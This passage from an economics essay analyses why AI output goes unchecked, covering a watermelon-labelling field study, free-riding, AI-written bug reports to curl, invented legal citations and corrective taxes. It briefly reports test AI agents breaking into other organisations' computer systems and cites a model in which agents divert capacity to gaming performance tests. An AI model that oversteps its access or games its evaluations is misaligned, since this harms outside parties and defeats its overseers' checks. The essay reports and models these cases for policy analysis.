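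### Labels on watermelons

Bai (2024), in *Melons as Lemons*, studied hidden quality outside the laboratory, among 60 watermelon sellers in 60 local markets in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang. Shoppers said they would pay 28% more for premium melons, but sellers offered a single pile at a single price. The sellers could have sorted the melons. In a test with 30 sellers and 150 shoppers, the sellers picked out sweeter melons fairly well, while the shoppers' choices were no sweeter than the rest. When Bai asked households whether any local seller was consistently better than the others, 98% said no.

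For eight weeks in the summer of 2014, a research team offered some sellers free "premium watermelon" labels for melons the sellers chose themselves. One group got cheap stickers, and another got the words cut into the rind by a laser machine that cost about $8,000. A third group got no labels.

Sellers with laser labels sold sweeter melons in their premium pile and earned 30–40% more from sales than sellers without labels. Sellers with stickers earned no more than those without labels. In an earlier survey, shoppers said that stickers were easy to fake and that a low-quality seller couldn't afford the laser. Sellers chose which melons to mark, so neither label was proof of quality. But shoppers started with more trust in the laser label, which made it worthwhile for sellers to use it on good melons.

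Bai also paid half of the sellers in each group a bonus if their premium melons passed random sweetness tests. After the bonus ended, quality held up in the laser group but seemed to fall in the sticker group. The following summer there was no free laser service, and every market went back to selling undifferentiated melons. Bai (2016), an earlier version of the study, estimated that an individual stall's extra profit was too small to cover the cost of the machine.

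A badge saying that a human has reviewed the code could fail as the sticker did, because buyers will ignore it if careless vendors can use it too. The melon sellers also had an easier job than a software vendor, because their customers could taste the product the same day and often came back the following week.

### When reputation, brands and warranties work

Critics of the lemons argument usually object that buyers and sellers have found ways around the problem. Arbel (2024) describes reputation as a reason for less regulation, since a seller who cheats loses business with other buyers, and notes that reviews and star ratings now let complete strangers trade. Some evidence supports this even for credence goods. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, while letting them diagnose their own problems did not.

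Reputation makes checking worthwhile when:

cost of the check < q × R

Here q is how much skipping the check raises the chance that a customer notices a fault and blames the right vendor, and R is the future profit the vendor would then lose. Suppose the $200 review of the payroll program lowers the chance of a serious fault by 20 percentage points, and an unhappy employer would take away $1,500 of future profit. If employers notice every fault and trace it to the vendor, skipping the review costs the vendor $300 on average, so the vendor pays for the review. If they trace only half of the faults, skipping costs $150 on average, so the vendor skips it. For a one-off sale with no customer reviews, R is close to zero.

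Reputation therefore works best with repeat purchases and with faults that appear quickly and have an obvious source. This is consistent with laboratory experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, cited by Dulleck and colleagues, in which reputation improved efficiency and competition improved it further. But the watermelon case shows that these conditions may not be enough. In Bai's model, the price equals the quality that buyers expect, so a new seller with good melons earns little extra while buyers remain suspicious. Careful sellers also sell the occasional bad melon, so buyers take longer to trust them, and some sellers will give up before they have earned a good reputation.

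A brand helps because a large firm has more future sales to lose and can spread the cost of a convincing signal over all of them. The laser machine was a bad investment for a single stall, but the agricultural company that invented it began using it in several cities a year after the experiment. If trust develops this way, it may favour large AI vendors over small ones that check just as carefully.

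A warranty can work without repeat purchases. Suppose a reviewed program has a 2% chance of a serious fault and an unreviewed one has a 10% chance. A promise to pay $1,000 for each fault costs the vendor an average of $20 per sale if the program was reviewed and $100 if it wasn't, so buyers can reasonably read the promise as a sign of quality. The promise also gives the vendor a direct reason to check the program. But the buyer has to notice the fault before the warranty expires and prove that the program caused it, and the vendor has to be able to pay.

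Employers can hold a payroll software vendor accountable for wage errors fairly well, because they renew their subscriptions, mistakes show up on payday, and there is usually one vendor to blame. The same vendor may face no consequences for a security hole for years, and by then the attacker may have come in through any of a dozen programs. Accountability is weakest for a developer's claims about very rare failures, because a clean record is little evidence for them and a large enough failure could bankrupt the firm that gave the warranty.

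All three remedies also depend on the customer being the one harmed. Workers whose tax the program miscalculates cannot cancel a subscription or claim on a warranty, and the vendor's reputation protects them only if their employers complain for them.

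## Benefits shared with rivals and costs passed to others

The argument's second and third premises are that rivals benefit from a vendor's checking and that outsiders lose when the vendor skips a check, even though neither group ever deals with the vendor. How much rivals gain depends heavily on the kind of checking. Among other losses, some outsiders spend time doing the checking themselves.

### Which checks rivals can use

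Suppose a reviewer at the payroll firm finds that the AI model has rounded a tax deduction the wrong way. Confirming that the firm's program now rounds correctly helps the employers who use it and their workers, but not a rival with a different program. Knowing that the model tends to make this mistake would help every vendor that uses the model.

Once published, test methods, fault records and audit tools can help many firms, so they are close to public goods. Reviewing a particular output is more like an ordinary private service, and it probably accounts for most of what firms spend on checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, every human review covered a change to the company's own code. The premise that rivals share the benefits of checking therefore applies to only part of this spending.

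Software that many firms build into their products is an exception, because one check of it helps all of them. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and has worked on it full time since 2019, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and other products (*The pressure*, 2026).

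Companies are allowed to use curl without paying, and many do. Stenberg (2026) notes that Apple has shipped it with its computers since 2001 without ever becoming a customer or a sponsor. The project sells support contracts, which offer benefits it can withhold from everyone else, such as early warning of a serious flaw.

In July 2026 curl's exhausted maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month but promised to keep supporting paying customers. A worried company could have bought a contract, and none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users were not worried. But free-riding would produce the same result, since a company that expects others to keep curl safe has no reason to pay. A month is also a short time for a large company to approve a contract.

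### How free-riding works

Free-riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. How much people free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains this with a walled city. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total work or on the wall's lowest point. If there are several walls, it may depend only on the highest.

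In his model, each party's payoff is:

P(F) × v − c × x

Here x is the party's effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, and v is what the party gains if the system works. P is the probability that it works, which rises with the combined effort F. Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, but his three cases also apply to AI checks.

| Case | Combined effort F | An AI check that fits |
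|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Vendors adding to a shared list of one model's mistakes |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Checks on the parts of one product, where a fault in any part is enough to break it |
| Best shot | The largest effort | A search for a flaw in shared software, where one good report makes the others redundant |

When success depends on the parties' total effort, a party acting alone stops when v × P′(F) = c, where P′ is the extra probability of success from one more unit of effort. For the group, effort should continue until the sum of everyone's v, multiplied by P′(F), falls to the lowest c. Private effort is therefore always too low. Varian also finds that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes, and the rest free-ride. This may be why curl's maintainers do so much of the work. Stenberg writes that they could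 ignore the reports but feel obliged to fix flaws in software they helped to put on so many devices.

Suppose ten vendors use the same AI model, and its mistakes will cost each of them $40,000 on average. A round of testing costs $12,000 and halves the remaining expected loss, and all ten can read the results. The first round saves each vendor $20,000, so it is worth buying even for a vendor who pays the whole bill. A second round would save each vendor only $10,000, so no vendor pays for it, although it would save the group $100,000. The group would do best with five rounds, because the fifth still saves $12,500 in total. With twenty vendors the best number would be six, but vendors acting separately would still pay for only one.

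In Varian's equations, best shot leads to the same result as total effort, with one party doing everything. That party's effort can still be large. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a free service called OSS-Scanner that looks for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Such searches presumably cost little for a company with its own models and computers, and they bring good publicity. Stenberg credits the scanner with finding one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which the project fixed in October 2026.

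In the weakest-link case, by contrast, nobody can rely on someone else's effort. On a Windows computer, for example, many applications install their own copies of curl's library, and updating one copy does not update the others. If all the parties have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach separately is also the best for the group. Extra effort helps only if everyone makes it, so for n parties the group's condition is n × v × P′ = n × c, and the n cancels out. A benefit to rivals therefore causes too little checking only if they can enjoy it without matching the effort.

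That result is fragile. No party gains by checking if none of the others do, so they could all end up making no effort, though Varian thinks they would probably settle on the better outcome. If their costs differ, the party with the highest cost determines how much everyone checks, while the best level for the group depends on the average cost. Adding parties makes it more likely that one of them has very high costs. The model also includes only the parties' own gains, so even its efficient outcome can leave outsiders with too little protection.

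Free-riding can also happen inside a firm. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm cited a court decision that ChatGPT had invented. The partner who drafted the text knew that other partners would review it, and the lead lawyer told the court that he did not consider it part of his final review to check the cases. This was a best-shot check, since any one of them could have caught the error by looking up the case. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows in theory that adding people who could each do the same task can make a system less reliable, because each may leave the task to the others.

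### When firms keep their findings secret

A firm may keep its findings secret so that no one can free-ride on them. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hoard failure records, and tell companies that verification is increasingly their "most defensible" technology. Rivals gain nothing from a fault record they never see, so the firm that pays for it keeps all of its value. The premise that rivals share the benefits would then seem to fail.

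Secrecy ends the free-riding among the ten vendors. Each must pay for its own first round of testing and stops there, because a second round would save it only $10,000, less than the round costs. If all ten rounds find the same mistakes, the vendors spend $120,000 in total to learn what they could have learned from one shared $12,000 round.

| Arrangement | Rounds paid for | Cost of testing | Losses that remain | Total |
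|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Each vendor tests in secret | 10 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| One tests, and the rest free-ride | 1 | $12,000 | $200,000 | $212,000 |
| All ten share the cost of five rounds | 5 | $60,000 | $12,500 | $72,500 |

Secrecy leads to ten times as much testing as free-riding does, but prevents no more harm. All ten products still contain the mistakes that a second round of testing would have found. High spending on verification is therefore poor evidence that an industry is checking its products well.

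Keeping records secret could lead to a better result than this if customers recognised quality. A vendor would pay for a second round if the new business added a little over $2,000 in profit. But customers often can't tell whether anyone checked a product, and some of the new business would be taken from rivals. Vendors could also sell their records to each other, but a buyer can't judge a list of mistakes without reading it, and after reading it has little reason to pay.

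The curl project has seen this kind of duplication. Security researchers usually report flaws privately so that attackers don't learn of them before there is a fix, but this also prevents researchers from seeing what others have already reported. Stenberg warns them that a project may have received the same report seven times before. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked researchers to report less serious flaws publicly. Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess these reports and that the lessons will be easier to find. Public reports give attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw, so the most serious ones stay private. Paying firms to publish every fault immediately would give attackers the same advantage, which public funding for shared test methods would avoid.

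### Harm that escapes and work that moves

The third premise is that faults that escape checking harm some people who are neither buyers nor sellers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Here the testing itself caused the harm, and the organisations harmed had no part in it.

A fault can also impose a cost on outsiders when they catch it before it does harm. An opposing lawyer who notices an invented citation may keep it from misleading the judge, but has done checking that the author skipped. If recipients could check as easily as producers, this would change only who does the work. But recipients may know less about the material, and several may repeat the same check. Producers who don't pay for the checking will also send out too much work.

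Suppose an AI tool can write a bug report for $1, and one report in twenty identifies a real bug and earns its sender $50. The sender spends $20 per success and makes a $30 profit. If a maintainer needs an hour worth $60 to check each report, every real bug costs the maintainers $1,200 to find. The sender would keep sending reports even if the bug were worth much less than $1,200.

### Bug reports to open-source maintainers

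For years curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security flaws. Junk reports, many of them written by AI, became a serious problem during 2025. LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, describes how Stenberg tried to shift the checking back to the people submitting reports. He required them to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some of them, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

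The junk then largely disappeared, but the workload still grew. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that since March the team has confirmed about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as in 2024. Many more of the rest describe ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. It has to assess six or seven reports to find one vulnerability.

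Unlike junk reports, the accurate ones identified flaws in curl's own code, so the people who found those flaws were doing some of the project's checking for free. But Stenberg lists work for each report that goes well beyond verification. After confirming the claim and judging its importance, he has to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, and publish an advisory. AI made finding flaws much easier, but left the rest of the work to the same few people.

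Even a careful, invited search left curl's maintainers with a lot of sorting. Stenberg describes the first batch from Anthropic's service in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It arrived in November 2026 and contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the reported vulnerability.

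These figures are unusually good evidence because one project has tracked its reports for years and knows how they turned out. But Stenberg doesn't record how many hours each report took, and he mostly infers the use of AI from the writing style. The bounty closed at about the time AI tools improved, so it is hard to tell whether removing the prize stopped the junk. Curl is also an unusually prominent target. Maintainers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, but only in an informal poll on social media.

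The burden may also be temporary. An HAProxy developer who commented on Stenberg's post thought projects were working through a long backlog of old bugs and would need fewer urgent releases afterwards. Stenberg is less sure, because bug fixes and new features keep introducing flaws. In October he expected no decrease for several months.

### Invented citations in court

Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner caught the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion of April 2026, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm admitted it had not followed its own protocols, so written rules don't guarantee checking even at a rich firm.

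The best count of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 1,333 cases in late April, up from around 90 a year earlier, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). It had 1,870 on 11 August, according to the lawyer's newsletter *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a blog that tracks the list, run by the vendor Vaquill. Since April it has grown at a fairly steady rate of about five cases a day.

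These totals show that judges and opponents are doing a lot of checking that authors skipped. They don't measure how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and the total would rise if courts looked harder. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database is crowd-sourced and therefore incomplete. The database also omits invented citations that nobody noticed, so it is a poor guide to how many errors have influenced a ruling.

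Sanctions give some idea of what the checking costs. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) covers a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the errors. That award comes closest to measuring the cost of checking passed to others, though it presumably covers arguing about the sanctions as well as looking up the cases.

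Other penalties vary widely. The Illinois court ordered the law firm to pay $50,000 and the lawyer another $10,000. A federal judge in Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations himself, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Sugar counted seven courts that imposed sanctions in the first six days of August 2026. One of them, in Connecticut, ordered a lawyer to pay $3,500 and referred the matter to the state bar.

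A fine may deter other lawyers, but unlike a fee award, it doesn't compensate the opponent for the time spent. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that these errors waste the time and money of both the opposing party and the court. When a court pays staff to look up invented cases, taxpayers bear the cost.

### AI output passed between colleagues

Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, call AI-generated work "workslop" if it looks finished but someone else has to sort it out. Fortune (2025) reported on their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them, and 16% from managers.

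In a later article, Fortune (2025) put the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. Applied to all 10,000, $186 a month would come to about $22 million a year, but the two figures roughly agree if it applies only to the 40% or so who had received workslop. Both figures rely on people's own estimates of their time and their opinions of a colleague's work.

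Most other surveys instead measure the time workers spend correcting or tending AI tools. The software company Zapier surveyed more than 1,100 US users of AI at work, and ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that they spent an average of four and a half hours a week correcting AI output. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) adds that 35% spent five hours or more. A survey covered by the Miami Herald found that most employees spend over six hours a week tending chatbots. Much of this time probably goes to checking output that people requested themselves, which is an ordinary burden of using the tool.

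AI can save time overall even when people spend hours correcting its output. In the Zapier survey, 92% said that AI made them more productive. Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* estimates that people lose about four hours to rework for every ten they gain, a net gain of about six. Workday and Zapier both sell workplace software, so neither is a neutral source.

Workslop is also weaker evidence of a market failure than the curl reports or the court filings. The employer pays both the person who saved time and the colleague who lost it, so the cost stays inside the firm, which can change its rules. But the firm may not know where the problem is. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Their colleagues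 would have had no particular reason to check that work more closely.

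## Corrective taxes: what to tax and at what rate

An employer who loses money to workslop can change the firm's own rules, but no single firm can set rules for a whole market. A government can put a price on the harm that skipped checks cause by using a corrective tax, which is a charge equal to the external cost of an act. Economists also call this a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. To apply it to verification, a government has to find something measurable that rises and falls with the harm.

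### Pigou's rule

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) states the rule as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit does to others. A firm that considers only its own costs then has the same incentives as one that considers everyone's.

In the worked example, each output has a 5% chance of a fault that costs $400, and the firm bears $100 of that. With a charge of t dollars on each escaped fault, the firm checks an output whenever:

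cost of the check < 5% × ($100 + t)

The costs of checks are spread evenly between $0 and $25, so a $300 charge raises the cost limit for checking from $5 to $20 and the share checked from 20% to 80%.

| Charge per escaped fault | Share of outputs checked | Cost of checking plus harm, per output | Tax paid, per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $16.50 | $0 |
| $150 | 50% | $13.13 | $3.75 |
| $300 | 80% | $12.00 | $3.00 |
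| $400 | 100% | $12.50 | $0 |

The $150 charge is only half the right amount, but it removes three-quarters of the waste. A government that is unsure how much harm faults do can therefore remove much of the waste with a cautious rate.

The tax should be $300 rather than the full $400, since the firm already bears $100 of the harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes the same subtraction for the consumer spending lost when firms replace workers with AI. In a market of ten firms, each already bears a tenth of the loss its own layoffs cause, so the tax covers the other nine-tenths.

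The charge also makes reliable AI models more valuable. If a better model cut the fault rate from 5% to 2%, an untaxed firm would save $2.58 per output, while a firm facing the $300 charge would save $5.28. Developers could raise prices for more reliable models even though they don't pay the tax.

### Faults that nobody traces

A government can only charge for faults that someone notices and traces to a firm. If it traces half of them, a $300 charge costs the firm an average of $150 per fault, so the firm checks 50% of its outputs. To restore the full incentive, the charge has to be $600. In general, it has to equal the external cost divided by the chance of tracing the fault. If that chance is one in a hundred, the charge for each traced fault is $30,000, which may be more than a small vendor can pay.

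A single multiplier also fails if some kinds of fault are easier to trace than others. Suppose half of a payroll program's faults are wage errors, which employers always trace, and half are security holes, which nobody traces. A $600 charge would then be twice the right amount for wage errors, so the vendor would check its arithmetic too much while still neglecting security.

Higher charges also give firms more reason to hide faults. A vendor that finds a fault in a program it has already sold could report it and pay $600, or say nothing and face a 50% chance of having to pay it. A lower charge for faults that firms report themselves would reduce this incentive. In this example, any charge below $300 would make reporting cheaper on average than saying nothing.

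### A levy on every output

Taxing every output without looking for faults would be simpler. When the firm checks 20% of its outputs, 4% of outputs contain an escaped fault, and the external cost is $12 per output.

But a flat levy of $12 leaves the checked share at 20%, because the firm pays the same whether or not it checks. The levy can only reduce the number of outputs. To see how much that achieves, suppose buyers could use up to 3,000 outputs a month, and the value of an output, after production costs, ranges evenly from $0 to $30. Firms compete, so the price just covers their costs, and outsiders bear all the harm that the firms don't.

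| | No tax | $12 levy on each output | $300 charge on each escaped fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share checked | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Firm's cost per output, including tax | $4.50 | $16.50 | $12 |
| Outputs sold | 2,550 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| Escaped faults | 102 | 54 | 18 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $16,200 | $5,400 |
| Net benefit to everyone | $1,913 | $9,113 | $16,200 |

The levy achieves about half of the possible gain here, because many of the outputs it stops were worth less than the harm they did. But it also stops 450 outputs that would have been worth making with proper checks, and it leaves three times as many faults in use as the fault charge does. It also gives firms no extra reason to buy a more reliable model.

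### What a tax office can measure

Most proposals for taxing AI would tax something easier to count than faults, and quantities that are easier to count usually have less to do with checking.

| Tax base | What is measurable | How a firm responds | How a firm avoids the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from escaped faults | Faults that someone notices and traces | Checks more and buys more reliable models | Conceals faults |
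| Unverified output | Whether the firm recorded a check | Checks more | Records checks that nobody made |
| Tokens | Billed usage, if the seller counts honestly | Uses less AI, including AI reviewers | Runs its own models or under-reports |
| Training compute | Chips and electricity used in large training runs | Trains fewer or smaller models | Trains abroad or stays just below a threshold |
| Installed capacity | Equipment in data centres | Builds less | Builds abroad |

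Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually bill by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on those bills. They acknowledge that a developer could report fewer tokens than it used, because only the developer sees the whole process. The count also varies with the language and with how a model splits up text.

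Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies audit the developers that rent their computers. If a cloud company can't verify a developer's token count from the outside, it charges an average rate for that type of model. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the outside checks and average rates are still unsolved research problems, so for now a token tax would need full inspections. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines may escape the system entirely.

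A token tax would also fall on checking done by AI, which is the larger problem for verification. A firm that uses AI reviewers, like the company He and colleagues studied, could cut its tax bill by switching them off. The tax would make human review cheaper relative to AI review, but the firm could also simply review less overall.

Governments could instead tax compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Irwin and colleagues think this would be easier to audit but less closely related to what the AI produces. If a developer halves the FLOPs needed to write a website, the compute tax halves, even though the website and any faults in it stay the same.

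A tax on training compute would track escaped faults even less closely. A developer trains a model once, and the harm depends on how many people then use it and how well they check its work. Developers would owe the same tax on two models trained with equal compute, even if one was never released. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that size thresholds encourage firms to restructure to avoid them. They add that a tax on every kind of training could discourage firms from adapting a general model to their own needs, even though doing so may make the model more reliable.

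Electricity is easy to meter, but a data centre's AI use is hard to separate from its other work. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and FLOPs as possible bases for corrective taxes on AI. These suit harms caused by energy use, but taxing electricity would not encourage verification, because a carefully checked output uses at least as much electricity as an unchecked one.

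### Charging for installed capacity

Pinter analyzes a tax on computing capacity in a two-sector model economy. Firms assign capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task their owners don't want, such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the greater the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Firms pay the tax when they install capacity, and the government returns the money to households.

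The table shows how each outcome starts to change as the charge rises from zero.

| Rate of change | Charge on sector 1 | Charge on sector 2 | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in sector 1 | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Capacity in sector 2 | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

These figures are derivatives from one illustrative example, not percentages or forecasts, and their signs are more informative than their sizes. Agents in sector 1 divert about 61% of their capacity, while those in sector 2 divert 0.25%. When sector 2 grows, sector 1's product becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws sector 1's agents back to useful work. A charge on sector 2 weakens that effect, so total diversion rises.

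A government that couldn't tell the sectors apart might still do some good with a common charge, which raised welfare in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. But the gain was small. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raised welfare as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption would.

Pinter also considers firms that can pay for verification to keep their agents on task, and finds that they don't always buy too little. If all firms verify more, production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. Without the shared risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare, but once the risk is included, more verification could raise or lower welfare. This is an exception to the argument that markets under-price verification, though it depends on how wages respond in the model.

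Moving a little spending from capacity to verification raises welfare in Pinter's one-sector model. This suggests using the proceeds of a capacity charge to subsidise verification instead of returning them to households.

### Taxing what nobody checked

A tax on unverified output rewards checking without requiring anyone to trace faults. An unchecked output does $15 of harm to others on average (5% of $300). If the firm paid a $15 tax on each output it didn't check, every check would save it $20 in tax and expected losses, so it would check 80% of its outputs.

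But the government has to know which outputs the firm really checked. A reviewer who approves an output without reading it saves the firm both the $15 tax and the cost of the check. To catch this, the government has to audit the firm's checks.

Suppose a tax office re-examines 2% of the outputs that a firm has declared checked. If the office could always recognise a false declaration, a penalty of $750 would cancel the $15 gain. But 95% of unread outputs contain no fault and look just like checked ones. The office can expose a false declaration only when it finds a fault, which happens for one false declaration in 1,000, so the penalty would have to be $15,000. In practice, it would again be a charge on faults.

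An auditor could estimate a firm's fault rate more cheaply from a random sample of outputs already in use. In 1,000 outputs, the auditor would expect about 10 faults if the firm checks 80% of its work, and about 40 if it checks 20%. The tax office could then estimate the total number of faults in the firm's outputs and charge $300 for each, without tracing any harm. If re-checking an output costs $12.50 on average, the sample costs $12,500. For a firm that makes 100,000 outputs a month, that is about 13 cents per output, which the tax would easily cover. For a firm that makes only 1,000, it is $12.50 per output, which is more than the waste the tax is meant to remove.

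Sampling still requires verification, but much less than checking everything. It works for faults an auditor can recognise, such as invented citations and arithmetic errors in payroll, but does little for security holes that nobody knows how to find.

### A lower rate for audited output

Firms could also volunteer for audits in return for a lower tax. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022) analyse this idea for pollution in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*. A firm can pay tax on its own verified emissions, or pay a tax on its output based on the average emissions of firms that haven't disclosed theirs.

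Suppose four payroll vendors of equal size check 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their outputs, so they do $3, $6, $9 and $12 of external harm per output. Without audits, each pays the average, $7.50. An audit costs $1 per output:

1. The two most careful vendors volunteer, since they would pay $4 and $7 including the audit.
2. The average for the other two rises to $10.50.
3. The vendor that does $9 of harm now volunteers as well, because it would pay $10.
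4. The last vendor pays $12, which is exactly the harm it does.

This is Akerlof's lemons process, but here it is useful because the careful vendors who leave the pool stay in business and their departure reveals who is left. An audited vendor also saves $15 in tax for each extra output it checks. Under the flat levy, checking more saved no tax. The process stops early if audits are expensive. When an audit costs $2 per output, only the two most careful vendors volunteer.

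Cicala and colleagues find that such a scheme would considerably outperform an ordinary output tax, both for methane from oil and gas fields and for carbon from imported steel. In their slides *Unraveling Climate Change* (2023), they estimate that it would cut methane from the Permian Basin in Texas by 80%, a gain worth $1.2 billion a year. These results come from a model that assumes the government knows total emissions, whereas nobody knows the total number of escaped AI faults.

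If the total is unknown, the government can set a high standard rate and reduce it for firms that pass an audit. But firms would then have an incentive to seek lenient auditors. Climate Investment Funds' *Designing Fiscal Instruments for Sustainable Forests* discusses commodity taxes that vary with how sustainably firms produce, and notes that governments know less about production than the firms they tax. This information gap is hardest to overcome where enforcement is weak, which is also where most deforestation happens.

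Faivre and Cen suggest tax exemptions for AI systems that score well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk much. The tests also don't measure whether the payroll vendor read the code the model wrote.

Voluntary audits may still help a tax office decide which vendors to check. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* finds patterns in Mexico's Clean Industry Program that are consistent with certification helping regulators target inspections. A tax office could likewise concentrate its sampling on vendors that decline an audit.

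### When the firm and the regulator disagree about the risk

A charge on harm influences a firm only through what the firm expects to pay. Suppose a firm believes that 2% of its outputs contain faults, but the true figure is 5%. With a $300 charge, it expects an unchecked output to cost it $8, so it checks 32% of them. The charge would have to be $900 to make this firm check 80%, and at that charge a rival with accurate beliefs would check everything. This firm would soon learn its true fault rate, but for rare or new kinds of harm, firms could disagree about the rate for years.

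*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models such disagreements. A developer has an algorithm that may harm people who don't use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, but the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited group. If the test is informative, everyone sees the results before the second-period decision.

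One possible tax charges the developer an amount equal to the harm after it has happened. If the developer and the regulator share the same beliefs, this tax leads to the right amount of testing and the right release decision. But an optimistic developer expects to owe less tax than the regulator does, and so releases algorithms that the regulator would hold back.

The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. In the worked example, the optimistic firm would respond to a $15 charge per unchecked output by checking 68%. This is closer to 80% but still too low, because the firm underestimates its expected losses by $3 per unchecked output. A charge of $18 would correct for this, but the regulator can't calculate the extra $3 without knowing what the firm believes. If the regulator asks, the firm will claim to be more worried than it is, because that would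 lower its charge.

Testing makes the right tax rate harder to calculate. A test is valuable because good results allow a profitable release later, and optimistic developers think good results are more likely. The same tax per user therefore leads developers to run tests of different sizes, so the regulator can at best get the size right on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy in two stages:

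1. The regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise, it limits the number of people who can use the algorithm during a test.
2. After the test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants to reach at least as many users as the limit allows, so they all test up to the limit.

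The size of the test depends on how quickly it produces information. In their formula, the chance of an informative result is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of test users, κ is the number that guarantees one, and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, then 100 users give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance. The first users therefore add the most information per person exposed to the risk.

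The case against taxes applies only to a tax with the same rate for every user, which fails mainly in setting the size of the test. In the second period, a simple tax works well if it takes nothing when the algorithm is worth releasing and all of the developer's revenue when it isn't. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a tax that jumped at the permitted number of users could reproduce their whole policy.

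They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the model can't show that a regulator should overrule a developer that knows more. They accept that charges for actual harm work well when developers are much better informed and there is little disagreement. But if a developer can't pay more than it earns, these charges fail even without disagreement, while the two-stage policy still works.

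A developer might run the test itself and report the results selectively, so someone would have to verify them, although checking one test is far easier than checking every output. The second stage is also useless if the release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The regulator then has to allow or forbid the release at the start.

### Taxes meant to raise money

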